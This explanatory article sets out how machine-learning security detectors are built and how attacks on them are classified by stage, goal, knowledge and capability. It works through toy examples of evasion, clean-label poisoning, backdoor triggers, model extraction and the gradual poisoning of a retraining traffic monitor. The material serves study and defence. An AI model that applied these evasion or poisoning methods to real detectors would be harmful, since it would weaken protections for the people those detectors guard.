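# Characterising attacks on machine learning in cybersecurity by stage, goal, knowledge and capability

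## Learned detectors and how they can be attacked

A learned detector is a security tool that uses a model fitted to past examples to classify files, messages, network traffic or program behaviour as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, spam filters and network monitors contain such models, usually alongside older handwritten rules. Using a learned model gives attackers more ways to attack it than they would have with an ordinary program. They can disguise the malware or spam they send, tamper with the training examples, or query the model until they can copy it. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning.

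Some of the earliest attacks on machine learning targeted security systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the evasion of spam filters to 2004 and the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. They describe an attack by its stage and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. All four refer to parts of the detector, so it helps to know those parts first.

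### From sample to decision

Building a detector begins with collecting samples. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, gathered more than 3.2 million files over 64 weeks for a public malware benchmark. Where the samples come from affects what the detector learns. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained Android malware classifiers on benign apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, which means the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, the detection rate of one classifier, Drebin, fell from 96% to 85%.

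Feature extraction then turns each sample into numbers. Joyce and colleagues compute 2,568 numbers for each Windows program, including its size, the randomness of its bytes, counts of suggestive strings and details of its digital signature. Extraction always discards some information. Google uses a model named Magika to identify file types in Gmail. The published version, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file, so the other bytes cannot affect its output.

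The model then computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also fewer correct detections. Depending on the product, the detector may block the file, quarantine it, delete it or only alert someone. One commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues discuss sends pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts.

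Products rarely rely on a single model. Gmail runs a fast scan for known signatures, then a router that identifies the file type, then a scanner specialised in that type. On a user's own machine, blocklists and signatures come first, then models that inspect the file, then monitoring of the running program. The last model in such a chain receives only the samples that earlier steps did not resolve. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects performance. In a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious programs), the detectors caught about 95% of malware while flagging 1% of benign programs. On recordings from real users' machines, the same methods caught about 17% when trained on sandbox recordings and about 49% when trained on recordings from real machines. Correcting for the easy samples that earlier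 steps remove was enough to lower the 95% to about 60%. The malware in this test had all slipped past one vendor's defences, so the figures describe the hard samples that a last line of defence is meant to catch, not the performance of the whole product.

Finally, the detector's decisions and their later corrections become part of the training data. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) lists retraining as an optional phase of the pipeline, but vendors of malware detectors probably can't skip it, since new malware families keep replacing old ones.

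### What detectors watch, and where their labels come from

Static malware detectors read a file without running it. Behavioural detectors monitor what a program does, mainly the requests it makes to the operating system. Labels for both come mostly from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products, though some vendors also pay analysts to label files. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious when at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign when none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded files that met neither condition.

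This method is circular, because the new detector learns from the verdicts of the old ones, but the 30-day wait helps. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but enough products flagged later. A vendor that labelled files on the first day would have trained its model to treat these as benign. The benchmark's own detector also had more trouble with them. Given one malicious and one benign file at random, it scored the malicious one higher 99.7% of the time on the ordinary test set, but 95.4% of the time when the malicious file came from this late-flagged group, which made misrankings roughly fifteen times as common.

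Spam and phishing filters look at words, senders, links and the appearance of web pages, and much of their labelling comes from recipients who press the "report" button. Some network intrusion detectors learn to recognise known attacks in traffic, while others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. The second approach can catch new attacks, but *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this as coming "at the cost of elevated false-positive rates". Reliable labels for network attacks are scarce, and Arp and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because labelling the attacks would require the detector one is trying to build. Detectors for industrial plants compare sensor readings such as pressure and flow with patterns from normal operation. Recorded attacks on plants are rare, so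 these models typically learn from periods that engineers presume to be free of attacks.

### A toy file detector

A very small detector makes the attacks easier to follow. It looks at four features of a program: whether it requests elevated (administrator) privileges, whether its code is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted until the program runs, how many strings typical of benign software it contains (counted from 0 to 3), and whether it carries a valid digital signature from its publisher. The score is

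score = 2.0 × privileges + 1.5 × packed − 0.9 × benign strings − 2.0 × signature − 1.0

and the detector flags a file when the score is above 0.

| File | Privileges | Packed | Benign strings | Signature | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious program | yes | yes | 0 | no | 2.5 | flag |
| The same, with two benign strings | yes | yes | 2 | no | 0.7 | flag |
| The same, with three benign strings | yes | yes | 3 | no | −0.2 | pass |
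| Harmless installer, unsigned | yes | no | 0 | no | 1.0 | flag |
| Harmless installer, signed | yes | no | 0 | yes | −1.0 | pass |

This detector is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) uses the same form as its simplest case. The gradient of the score, which is how much the score changes with a small change in each feature, is the list of weights. Real detectors are less transparent. The benchmark model of Joyce and colleagues combines hundreds of decision trees, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

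### Two kinds of error, and why one of them must be so rare

A false positive is a benign sample that the detector flags, like the unsigned installer in the table, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign samples it flags. A false negative is a malicious sample that the detector passes, like the program with three benign strings, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious samples it passes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the toy detector flagged only scores above 1.2, the unsigned installer would pass, but so would the malicious program with two benign strings.

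A detector with low false-negative and false-positive rates can still be useless, because malicious samples are rare. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reports that MalwareFormer, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, missed 245 of 17,211 malicious test files (a false-negative rate of 1.42%) and raised false alarms on 253 of 13,022 benign ones (a false-positive rate of 1.94%). On that test set, where more than half the files are malicious, 98.5% of its alarms are correct.

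Now suppose a company encounters 100,000 new files a day, of which ten are malicious. The same detector catches 9.9 of the ten on average, but it also flags 1.94% of the other 99,990, which makes 1,940 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 is correct. Catching all ten malicious files would hardly change that figure. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would leave about one false alarm a day and make about nine alarms in ten correct. *Bytes to Threats* claims improved reliability "under realistic class distributions", but more than half of its test files are malware, a far higher share than a company sees.

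The argument that intrusion detectors need very low false-positive rates goes back to Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to soon learn to ignore them all. Progress since then has been slow, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the false-positive rate of most learned intrusion detectors at around one in 100. For malware, Joyce and colleagues write that many tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Their untuned benchmark detector catches 94.48% of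 malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on volume, though. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public library of Python packages, a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant about two false alarms a day. In a company that used far fewer packages, a rate of 10% meant little more than one a day, so the security team could accept the higher rate to catch more malicious packages. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which deals with attackers who misuse tools already on the machine, prefers extra false alarms to missed attacks as long as analysts can sift them. This condition matters because, as the paper warns, a flood of alerts obscures the real ones.

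All this helps attackers. A vendor who learns that disguised malware scores just under the threshold cannot simply lower the threshold, because doing so could also flag thousands of harmless files with similar scores.

### Four attacks on the toy detector

Evasion means altering a malicious sample at deployment so that the detector passes it. For example, adding three benign strings to the malicious program lowers its score from 2.5 to −0.2. Poisoning means altering the training data, the labels or the model so that the detector learns something the attacker wants. Packed malware labelled benign in the training set, for instance, could shrink the +1.5 weight on packed code. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. If the toy detector had a fifth feature for some rare string, mislabelled training files could give that string a weight of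 −5, and any file containing it would pass while other files scored as before. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour, usually from its answers to queries. If the toy detector revealed its scores, five well-chosen files would be enough to recover its four weights and constant.

### How security differs from image recognition

Much of the research on fooling learned models has used images, typically changing pixels until a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that, with a few exceptions, nobody stands to gain from such mistakes. Ransomware developers do gain from fooling a detector, because they get paid only if their program runs, and it runs only if the detector doesn't block it. So, unlike photos of cats, the malicious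 samples a detector encounters next year will partly be a response to the detector itself.

The inputs also differ. Methods built for images rely on small changes, such as making a pixel very slightly darker, but many security features can't be changed in small steps. Rosenberg and colleagues take the example of a program's request to write a file, and ask whether a slight change to it would be a request to read a file or a request to write somewhere else. Similarly, bringing the toy detector's score from 2.5 down to 0 takes 2.5 / 0.9, or about 2.8 benign strings, so the attacker must add three whole strings. The altered program must also still run and do its damage, whereas changing an image's pixels still leaves a valid image.

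An attacker can, however, alter a program more freely than an image. A doctored image has to look unchanged to people, so researchers limit how much of it an attack may alter. Nobody looks at a program's bytes in that way. Nasr and colleagues argue that a file is malware if it behaves as malware, however many bytes its author changed, and that malware authors have long encrypted and rewritten whole files to escape signatures. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes in their experiments, but as a rough gauge of an attack's difficulty and a way to compare defences.

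## The schemes used to characterise attacks

Suppose the vendor of the toy detector claims that it is robust against malware authors who add benign strings. The claim is true if they can add at most two strings to the malicious program, which keeps the score at 0.7 or above, but false if they can add three. A malware author who obtains a valid signature needs only one string to lower the score to −0.4. Nobody can test the claim until the vendor says what kind of attacker it covers. Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model, and the schemes below are attempts to settle what it should contain.

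### What a threat model is for

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a statement of the conditions under which a defence should be secure and exactly what it guarantees. It typically covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. A vendor could make the claim impossible to refute by dismissing every successful attack as one the detector was never meant to stop. If every attack counted, the claim would be false, because an attacker who can rewrite a model's weights can defeat any detector.

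Stating the attacker's capabilities precisely also makes robustness measurable. One chooses a distance d between an input x and an altered version x′, and a limit ε on how far the attacker may go. A common measure for a model f is then

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) < ε ]

where y is the correct label and L is the loss, meaning how wrong the output is. Another is the average smallest distance at which an attacker can cause an error. If d counts added strings and the attacker may change nothing else, that smallest distance is three for the malicious program. The toy detector has so few possible inputs that one can check them all. For real models an exact calculation is usually intractable, so researchers estimate the worst case from the attacks they try, and a weak attack will make a detector look better than it is.

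The threat model also limits which attacks critics can count as breaking a defence. If the vendor claims only that the detector withstands two added strings, the attack with the signature is worth knowing about, but by the rule of Carlini and colleagues it does not break the defence. This gives defenders a reason to assume a weak attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends that threat models avoid unrealistic constraints and at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

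### The general schemes

Most later schemes build on the one that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They had network intrusion detectors in mind, and they used the word "attack" only for attacks on the learning system, as opposed to intrusions into the computers it protects. They classified attacks along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by other means, such as probing the trained detector.
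- Security violation. An integrity attack gets malicious samples classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes unusable.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one sample or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any sample from a broad class. This axis is a continuous range.

Two options on each of three axes make eight classes of attack, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates with a spam filter. In the causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends innocent messages made of the same words in a different order. If the filter retrains on these, it may learn to treat the words as harmless. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to deliver, and indiscriminate if any of many variants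 would do. In the causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into spam so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail. In the exploratory attacks, which need no retraining, the spammer disguises the spam (integrity) or floods somebody's inbox (availability). By 2010 the definition of an availability attack had also shifted, from causing both false positives and false negatives to causing a denial of service, "usually via false positives".

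The scheme had no place for theft as a goal. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues did recognise that attackers might probe a detector for information, but they treated this as a form of influence. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper that shares the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* with the later NIST report, added privacy as a third security violation, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information used in training. They also described secure learning as a game in four steps:

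1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses one procedure for contaminating the training data and another for contaminating the data the detector will later classify.
3. H produces a detector f from the contaminated training data.
4. f classifies the contaminated later data, and one compares its answers with the true labels.

An exploratory attacker can't use the first of the two procedures. The goal and the specificity determine which errors at step 4 the attacker cares about. But neither the game nor the axes distinguish attackers by how much they know about f, so a spammer who knows every weight in the filter falls into the same class as one who is guessing. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, reasoning that it is safer to overestimate an attacker.

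Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, making knowledge a separate category. The goal combines the earlier categories of security violation and specificity. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the detector gives. Capability covers the attack's influence, whether it changes the proportions of malicious and benign samples, how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter and how far.

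If the attacker is rational, these descriptions are enough to derive the best attack. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, write the problem as

find the D′ in Φ(D) that makes A(D′, θ) largest

where D is the set of samples the attacker starts with, Φ(D) contains every altered version that the attacker's capability allows, θ is the attacker's knowledge, and A measures how well a version serves the goal. In the toy case, D is the malicious program, Φ(D) is its four versions with zero to three added strings, θ includes the detector's weights, and A can be the score with its sign reversed. A then takes the values −2.5, −1.6, −0.7 and 0.2, so three strings is the best attack and the only one that works. Limiting the attacker to two strings would remove the last version from Φ(D), and the best remaining attack would fail. Replacing the weights with the attacker's estimates gives a surrogate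 attack, which may or may not work on the real detector.

In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the whole data pipeline, since an attacker can interfere at any point between the collection of samples and the action taken on a decision. During training, the weakest attacker can only read some of the data, which may be enough to train a surrogate model. Stronger attackers can insert or modify examples, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm itself. At inference, when the trained model classifies new inputs, attackers differ mainly in what they know. *SoK* therefore treats knowledge as a capability, whereas Biggio and colleagues had separated the two.

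Papernot and colleagues also asked whether each goal applies to the model or to the system around it. Integrity applies to both, but they argue that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation, because a loss of availability means that people lose access to the system. The surrounding system also matters for integrity. In their example, an intrusion detector raises an alarm only above a certain confidence, so an attacker can silence the alarm just by lowering the model's confidence. The three-string attack on the toy detector works the same way.

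### Seven characteristics for cybersecurity

Rosenberg and colleagues were inspired by the scheme of Barreno and colleagues but thought that cybersecurity needed more fields, for four reasons. First, some characteristics are specific to security, such as which features an attack alters and whether it produces a working sample. Second, other characteristics matter more in security, above all the attacker's knowledge, since people attacking a security product rarely know much about its model. Third, certain fields reveal gaps in the research, because attacks already studied on images had hardly been tried on security tools. Fourth, some goals differ in importance, such as availability attacks, which are of limited use elsewhere but very relevant to security.

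Their seven characteristics follow the order of an attack, starting with what the attacker knows and can access, followed by the type of attack, the features it alters and its output. The table gives all seven for the three-string evasion, assuming the attacker has obtained the toy detector's formula but none of its training files.

| Phase | Characteristic | Possible values | Three-string evasion |
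|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker's knowledge | black-box, grey-box, white-box, transparent-box | white-box |
| Threat model | Training-set access | none, read, add, modify | none |
| Attack type | Goal | confidentiality, integrity, availability | integrity |
| Attack type | Targeted phase | training, inference | inference |
| Attack type | Targeting | label-indiscriminate, label-targeted, feature-targeted | label-indiscriminate |
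| Altered features | Perturbed features | a feature type and a file format | printable strings in a program file |
| Output | Attack's output | feature-vector, end-to-end | feature-vector |

A label-indiscriminate attack aims for any wrong label and a label-targeted attack for a particular one, but the toy detector has only two labels, so the two are the same here. Feature-targeted attacks are backdoors. The calculation only changes a count from 0 to 3, so its output makes it a feature-vector attack. It becomes an end-to-end attack once somebody builds the altered program and finds that it still runs and does its damage. That step is relatively easy in this case, since Rosenberg and colleagues note that appending strings to the end of a program is far easier than adding requests to the operating system. They classify many published attacks on traffic detectors as feature-vector attacks because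 the researchers altered statistics about packets without showing how to produce the packets.

Changing one field at a time shows which ones the attack depends on. If the knowledge is black-box, the attacker can no longer calculate how many strings the program needs, but can still submit it with one, two and then three strings, and the third version passes. If the detector accepts only two queries, this search fails. If the perturbed feature is the signature, the score falls only to 0.5 and the detector still flags the file. Of the four features, only the strings can get this program past the detector when changed alone. Unpacking the program leaves the score at 1.0, and removing its elevated privileges lowers the score only to 0.5 and may stop the program from working.

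Other changes to one entry require a change to a second. If the targeted phase becomes training, training-set access cannot be "none", because poisoning requires permission to add or modify training data. An attacker who gains permission to add training files, however, can still ignore it and evade the detector as before. Changing the goal to availability can also require a second change. If the attacker wants the detector to block the signed installer, which scores −1.0, adding strings to malware will not help, because it does not affect the installer. The attacker would have to change the detector, for example by poisoning the training data until the constant rises from −1.0 to 0.5, which would raise the installer's score to 0.5 as well.

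The seven fields record which feature the attacker alters but not by how much, and the vendor's claim depended on that amount. Attacks that add two strings and attacks that add three therefore get identical records. Rosenberg and colleagues include a limit on the number of queries as a variant of each level of knowledge. Biggio and colleagues' earlier description of capability covers the extent of the change to the sample. A record meant to support a claim of robustness needs to include that extent too.

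### How the terms correspond

The NIST scheme of Vassilev and colleagues is meant to unify the earlier ones. It separates predictive models, the kind used in most detectors, from generative ones, and lists six attacker capabilities for the predictive kind, ranging from control of training data to query access. Its central diagram groups attacks by goal and connects each one to the capabilities it requires. For example, an evasion attack requires control of the inputs at deployment, and a backdoor attack usually requires control of the training data as well. The March 2025 edition is still the current one on NIST's page, which lists an error in the edition's index of attacks.

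There is not yet a standard vocabulary for characterising attacks. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to learned models, uses "threat models" as a heading for attacker knowledge alone. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a study of evasion in networks of connected devices, classifies white-box and black-box attacks under capability. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds attack frequency, which the others lack, to separate one-step attacks from those that refine a sample over many queries. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* credits NIST with a definition of data poisoning that includes data injected at inference, although Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage.

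The table below translates between the main schemes.

| Meaning | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Papernot and colleagues | Rosenberg and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on training | causative | causative, or poisoning | training phase | training phase | training stage |
| Attack on the trained model | exploratory | exploratory, or evasion | inference phase | inference phase | deployment stage |
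| Integrity | false negatives | evasion without disturbing normal operation | outputs the attacker chooses | wrong output for some or all inputs | predictions that suit the attacker |
| Availability | denial of service, usually through false positives | loss of normal functions for legitimate users | worse quality, speed or access | system unavailable or regular use blocked | loss of timely, reliable access |
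| Theft of information | no term | privacy | confidentiality and privacy | confidentiality | privacy compromise |
| Inside knowledge | assumed, not classified | perfect, limited or zero knowledge | white-box or black-box, as a capability | black-, grey-, white- or transparent-box | white-, grey- or black-box |
| Reading training data | assumed in many cases | knowledge | capability | training-set access | knowledge |
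| Changing training data | influence | capability | capability | training-set access | capability |
| Choice of samples or errors | targeted or indiscriminate | the same, plus specific or generic errors | any wrong output, or a chosen one | label-indiscriminate, label-targeted or feature-targeted | part of an attack's name, as in "targeted poisoning" |

Two words in this table are especially likely to mislead because papers use them differently. Barreno and colleagues use "targeted" for attacks on particular samples, but many later papers use it for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Biggio and Roli introduced the separate term "error specificity" to distinguish the two meanings. Only the first meaning is useful for a detector with two labels. "Exploratory" originally included evasion, but *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses it only for attacks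 that extract information and calls evasion "exploitative".

The disagreement over "privacy" and "confidentiality" is mostly about names. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is more common in traditional cybersecurity, but say they chose "privacy" because machine learning researchers tend to use it for both stealing a model and exposing its training data. Biggio and Roli use both words in a single column heading. For detectors, "confidentiality" seems the better choice. Someone who copies an antivirus model has stolen a trade secret and perhaps learned how to evade the model, but has not necessarily learned anything about a person. If a spam filter was trained on private mail, an attack may also harm the people who wrote the messages, and the narrower word "privacy" is useful for that harm.

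Counting access to training data as part of knowledge has more practical effect, because it can change an attack's category. The attacker in the worked record knows every weight of the toy detector but has never seen its training files. Rosenberg and colleagues would call this white-box knowledge with no training-set access. Under the NIST definitions it is a grey-box attack, because white-box knowledge includes the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues list an attacker who knows the parameters but not the data among their grey-box examples. For evasion, recording training-set access separately is more informative, because an attacker who already has the weights gains little from the training files.

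The separate field also has a flaw. Its four values seem to form a scale in which each includes the one before, but an attacker who can add data can't necessarily read it. A spammer, for example, can add messages to a filter's training data by sending them to its users without being able to read those users' other mail. A careful record would list each permission separately.

The last disagreement is about whether knowing the defence is a separate level of knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues treat it as one. In their scheme, a white-box attacker knows the model, and a transparent-box attacker also knows how the defender has protected it. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the defence in their definition of white-box. Suppose the vendor protects the toy detector by counting at most one benign string per file. An attacker who knows the weights but not this rule adds three strings,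 gets a score of 1.6 and fails. An attacker who also knows the rule adds one string and, if able to obtain a signature, gets −0.4 and passes. Rosenberg and colleagues' definitions make the first attack white-box and the second transparent-box.

Carlini and colleagues would give the first result almost no weight, because they hold that a threat model should always assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They consider an evaluation against attackers unaware of the defence to be "of very limited utility". They call such attackers "zero-knowledge", but Biggio and Roli use that term for attackers with little or no knowledge of the model.

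This position is a sound standard for testing defences, but the separate label still helps when reading published results, since a study may report a white-box attack that made no attempt to bypass the defence. The label's weakness is that it sits at the top of the scale, which implies that an attacker who knows the defence knows everything else too. Carlini and colleagues also apply their rule to black-box attackers, and a malware author might well read a paper describing a product's defence without ever seeing the product's weights. None of the four levels fits that person, so it is clearer to ask separately what the attacker knows about the model and about the defence.

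## When the attack happens: training, deployment and retraining

Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a detector into a training stage, in which the vendor fits the model, and a deployment stage, in which the model classifies new samples. A malware author who attacks at deployment has to find an input that the finished model misclassifies. One who attacks during training can change the model, but only indirectly, because the vendor still runs the training. The division works less well for detectors that keep retraining, for backdoors, and for models that somebody tampers with before the vendor receives them.

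### Evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems

Rosenberg and colleagues describe evasion as a search for the smallest change that alters the detector's decision. For a malicious sample, and with the model's parameters written out, the problem is

find the smallest r such that f(x + r; w) = benign and x + r is in V

where x is the list of the sample's features, r is the change to them, f is the detector's decision, w stands for the model's parameters, and V is the set of valid inputs. For the toy detector, w is the four weights and the constant. The malicious program is x = (1, 1, 0, 0), meaning that it requests privileges, is packed, has no benign strings and has no signature. If the attacker can only add strings, the solution is r = (0, 0, 3, 0).

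Whether or not the attacker knows w, it stays the same throughout the search, so testing a candidate r takes one calculation or one query. Malware authors can use any r that works, even if it isn't the smallest.

In poisoning, w is no longer fixed. The attacker chooses some training data, the defender trains on it, and the attacker benefits or not depending on the model that comes out:

choose P, with at most b samples, to make G(w\*) as large as possible,
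where w\* is the w that makes L(w; T + P) as small as possible

T is the clean training set, P is the set of samples that the attacker adds, and b is the attacker's budget. L is the training loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters w fits the combined data, and w\* is the set of parameters the defender ends up with. G is the attacker's gain, such as the number of the attacker's programs that the detector will pass. This is a bilevel problem because the second line is an optimisation problem inside the first. The defender solves the second line by running the training procedure as designed.

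A variant of the toy detector shows both levels. Suppose the vendor keeps the weights and the constant but learns the threshold, placing it halfway between the average scores of the benign and malicious training files. The 100 benign files have an average score of −2.5 and the 100 malicious files all score 2.5, so the threshold is 0. The attacker wants the detector to pass a malicious program that contains two benign strings and scores 0.7.

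The attacker can add harmless unsigned installers to the benign training files. Each scores 1.0 and raises the benign average, and the attacker needs 67 of them to push the threshold past 0.7. Packed unsigned installers score 2.5, so 39 are enough. With a budget of 38, the threshold reaches only 0.69 and the attack fails. Choosing the packed installers is the outer problem, and computing the new threshold is the inner one. Here the inner problem takes one line of arithmetic, but for a real detector each candidate P would require training a new model. Attackers therefore use approximations, or solve the problem on a surrogate model and rely on transfer.

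### Clean labels and the poisoned fraction

The installers in this example are harmless, so "benign" is their correct label. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning clean-label when the attacker supplies training samples without controlling their labels. In label flipping, the attacker attaches wrong labels, for instance by marking malware as benign. Before the term "clean-label" existed, Barreno and colleagues described a clean-label attack in which a spammer sends innocent messages containing the words of a future spam campaign.

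Malware authors usually have to poison training data without controlling its labels. As *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* pointed out in 2012, attackers can rarely reach a vendor's training database, but they can supply new samples through public repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that collect malware). *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual route, in which the attacker uploads files to a service such as VirusTotal and vendors buy them with the labels that its antivirus engines assign. An attacker who controls none of those engines can't choose a file's label, but can upload a file that correctly receives the label they want. Such clean-label attacks typically need more samples than attacks with false labels, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

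Researchers usually state the budget as a poisoned fraction, the share of the training set that the attacker supplies. Some divide by the size of the original set and others by its size after poisoning, so the 39 installers are either 19.5% of the original 200 files or 16.3% of the enlarged set. At the fractions in most studies, around 1%, the two methods give nearly the same result.

A bigger difficulty is that a fraction of the training set doesn't measure how much work the attack takes. In the experiments of Severi and colleagues, 1% of the training set was 6,000 files. They also write that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and 1% of that is between 100,000 and several million. An attacker may be able to automate the uploads, but a vendor is more likely to notice a million related files than 6,000, and may sample or remove near-duplicates before training. Published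 fractions are best read as a measure of the model's sensitivity, not of the effort needed to reach that fraction at a real vendor.

### Detectors that retrain on what they accept

When a detector retrains on data collected during deployment, an attacker can influence the next version while the current one is running. For example, a monitor might flag any day on which network traffic exceeds 1.5 times the mean of the last ten accepted days. Traffic has been steady at 100 units, so the threshold is 150. An attacker wants to move enough data out of the network to bring a day's total to 200, and starts by adding enough traffic to bring each day's total to 95% of the current threshold.

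| Day | Mean of last ten accepted days | Threshold | Day's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 150.0 | 142.5 |
| 2 | 104.3 | 156.4 | 148.6 |
| 3 | 109.1 | 163.7 | 155.5 |
| 4 | 114.7 | 172.0 | 163.4 |
| 5 | 121.0 | 181.5 | 172.4 |
| 6 | 128.2 | 192.3 | 182.7 |
| 7 | 136.5 | 204.8 | 194.5 |

On day 7 the monitor would accept a total of 200, which it would have flagged on any of the previous six days. If the attacker continues this way, the threshold reaches 275 on day 11, when all ten days in the monitor's memory include attack traffic. It then grows by roughly 7% a day.

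Rosenberg and colleagues class attacks of this kind as attacks on the inference phase, their name for deployment. They acknowledge that such an attack also has a poisoning effect, but argue that this is usually a by-product and not the attacker's main aim. They add that even when the attacker does want the poisoning, it usually succeeds only if the evasion succeeds, so they consider evasion the primary goal in either case.

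The first reason describes what attackers usually want, and it fits some of them. An attacker content with a total of 142.5 every day would get through whether or not the monitor retrained, and the rising threshold would be a bonus. The reason does not fit the attacker in the table, who sends six days of traffic solely to move the threshold.

The second reason seems mistaken, because getting the poisoned traffic past the monitor is a necessary step in the attack rather than its goal. Every clean-label attack has a step like this. A harmless installer has to receive a benign label before it can shift the toy detector's threshold, and nobody would call uploading it an evasion attack on the antivirus engines that label it. The only difference is that the traffic monitor labels its own training data, by treating the traffic it accepts as benign. The extra traffic of the first six days could also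 be meaningless padding. Evasion means disguising a malicious sample, and in that case the attacker would have none to disguise until day 7.

A better test is whether the attack would still reach its goal if the detector stopped updating. With the threshold frozen at 150, a daily total of 142.5 still passes, so an attacker who wants no more than that is carrying out a deployment attack. A total of 200 never passes, so the attacker in the table depends on retraining. If this were labelled an inference attack, its entry for training-set access in the scheme of Rosenberg and colleagues would ordinarily be "none", although the attacker adds a sample to the training set every day. Defenders using that label might also try to make the current model harder to fool, which would achieve little because a total of 142.5 is below the threshold and the monitor's rule allows it.

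*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies the same weakness in a more complicated network monitor, evaluating several ways to poison one based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. The monitor treats variation along those directions as normal and flags traffic that departs too far from them.

To see how an attacker can exploit this, suppose the traffic on two network links always rises and falls together, with a variance of 100 on each. The normal direction is then equal movement on both links. A burst of 20 units on the second link alone lies 20/√2, or 14.1 units, from that direction, and a monitor that flags distances above 10 will catch it. Suppose that during training the attacker adds erratic traffic to the second link, unrelated to the ordinary traffic and with a variance of 150. The direction of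 greatest variation turns towards the second link and becomes one unit on the first for every two on the second. The same burst is now 20/√5, or 8.9 units, away, and the monitor misses it. The extra traffic need not resemble the later attack in size or timing, as long as it makes the relevant link look naturally erratic. Rubinstein and colleagues called this approach variance injection in a 2008 abstract. *Antidote* also proposes a defence that uses statistical methods that a small amount of bad data can't easily distort.

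Industrial detectors often retrain too, because a plant's normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls some sensors can feed in readings that imitate a later attack until the detector treats them as normal. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, studied this kind of poisoning on autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and raise an alarm when they reproduce a reading badly. Unlike the traffic monitor, a plant can react to false readings. A controller that receives one may open a valve or stop a pump, which changes the readings the attacker was trying to imitate. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* examines how well the attacks work when the plant actively counters them.

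### Backdoors need two stages

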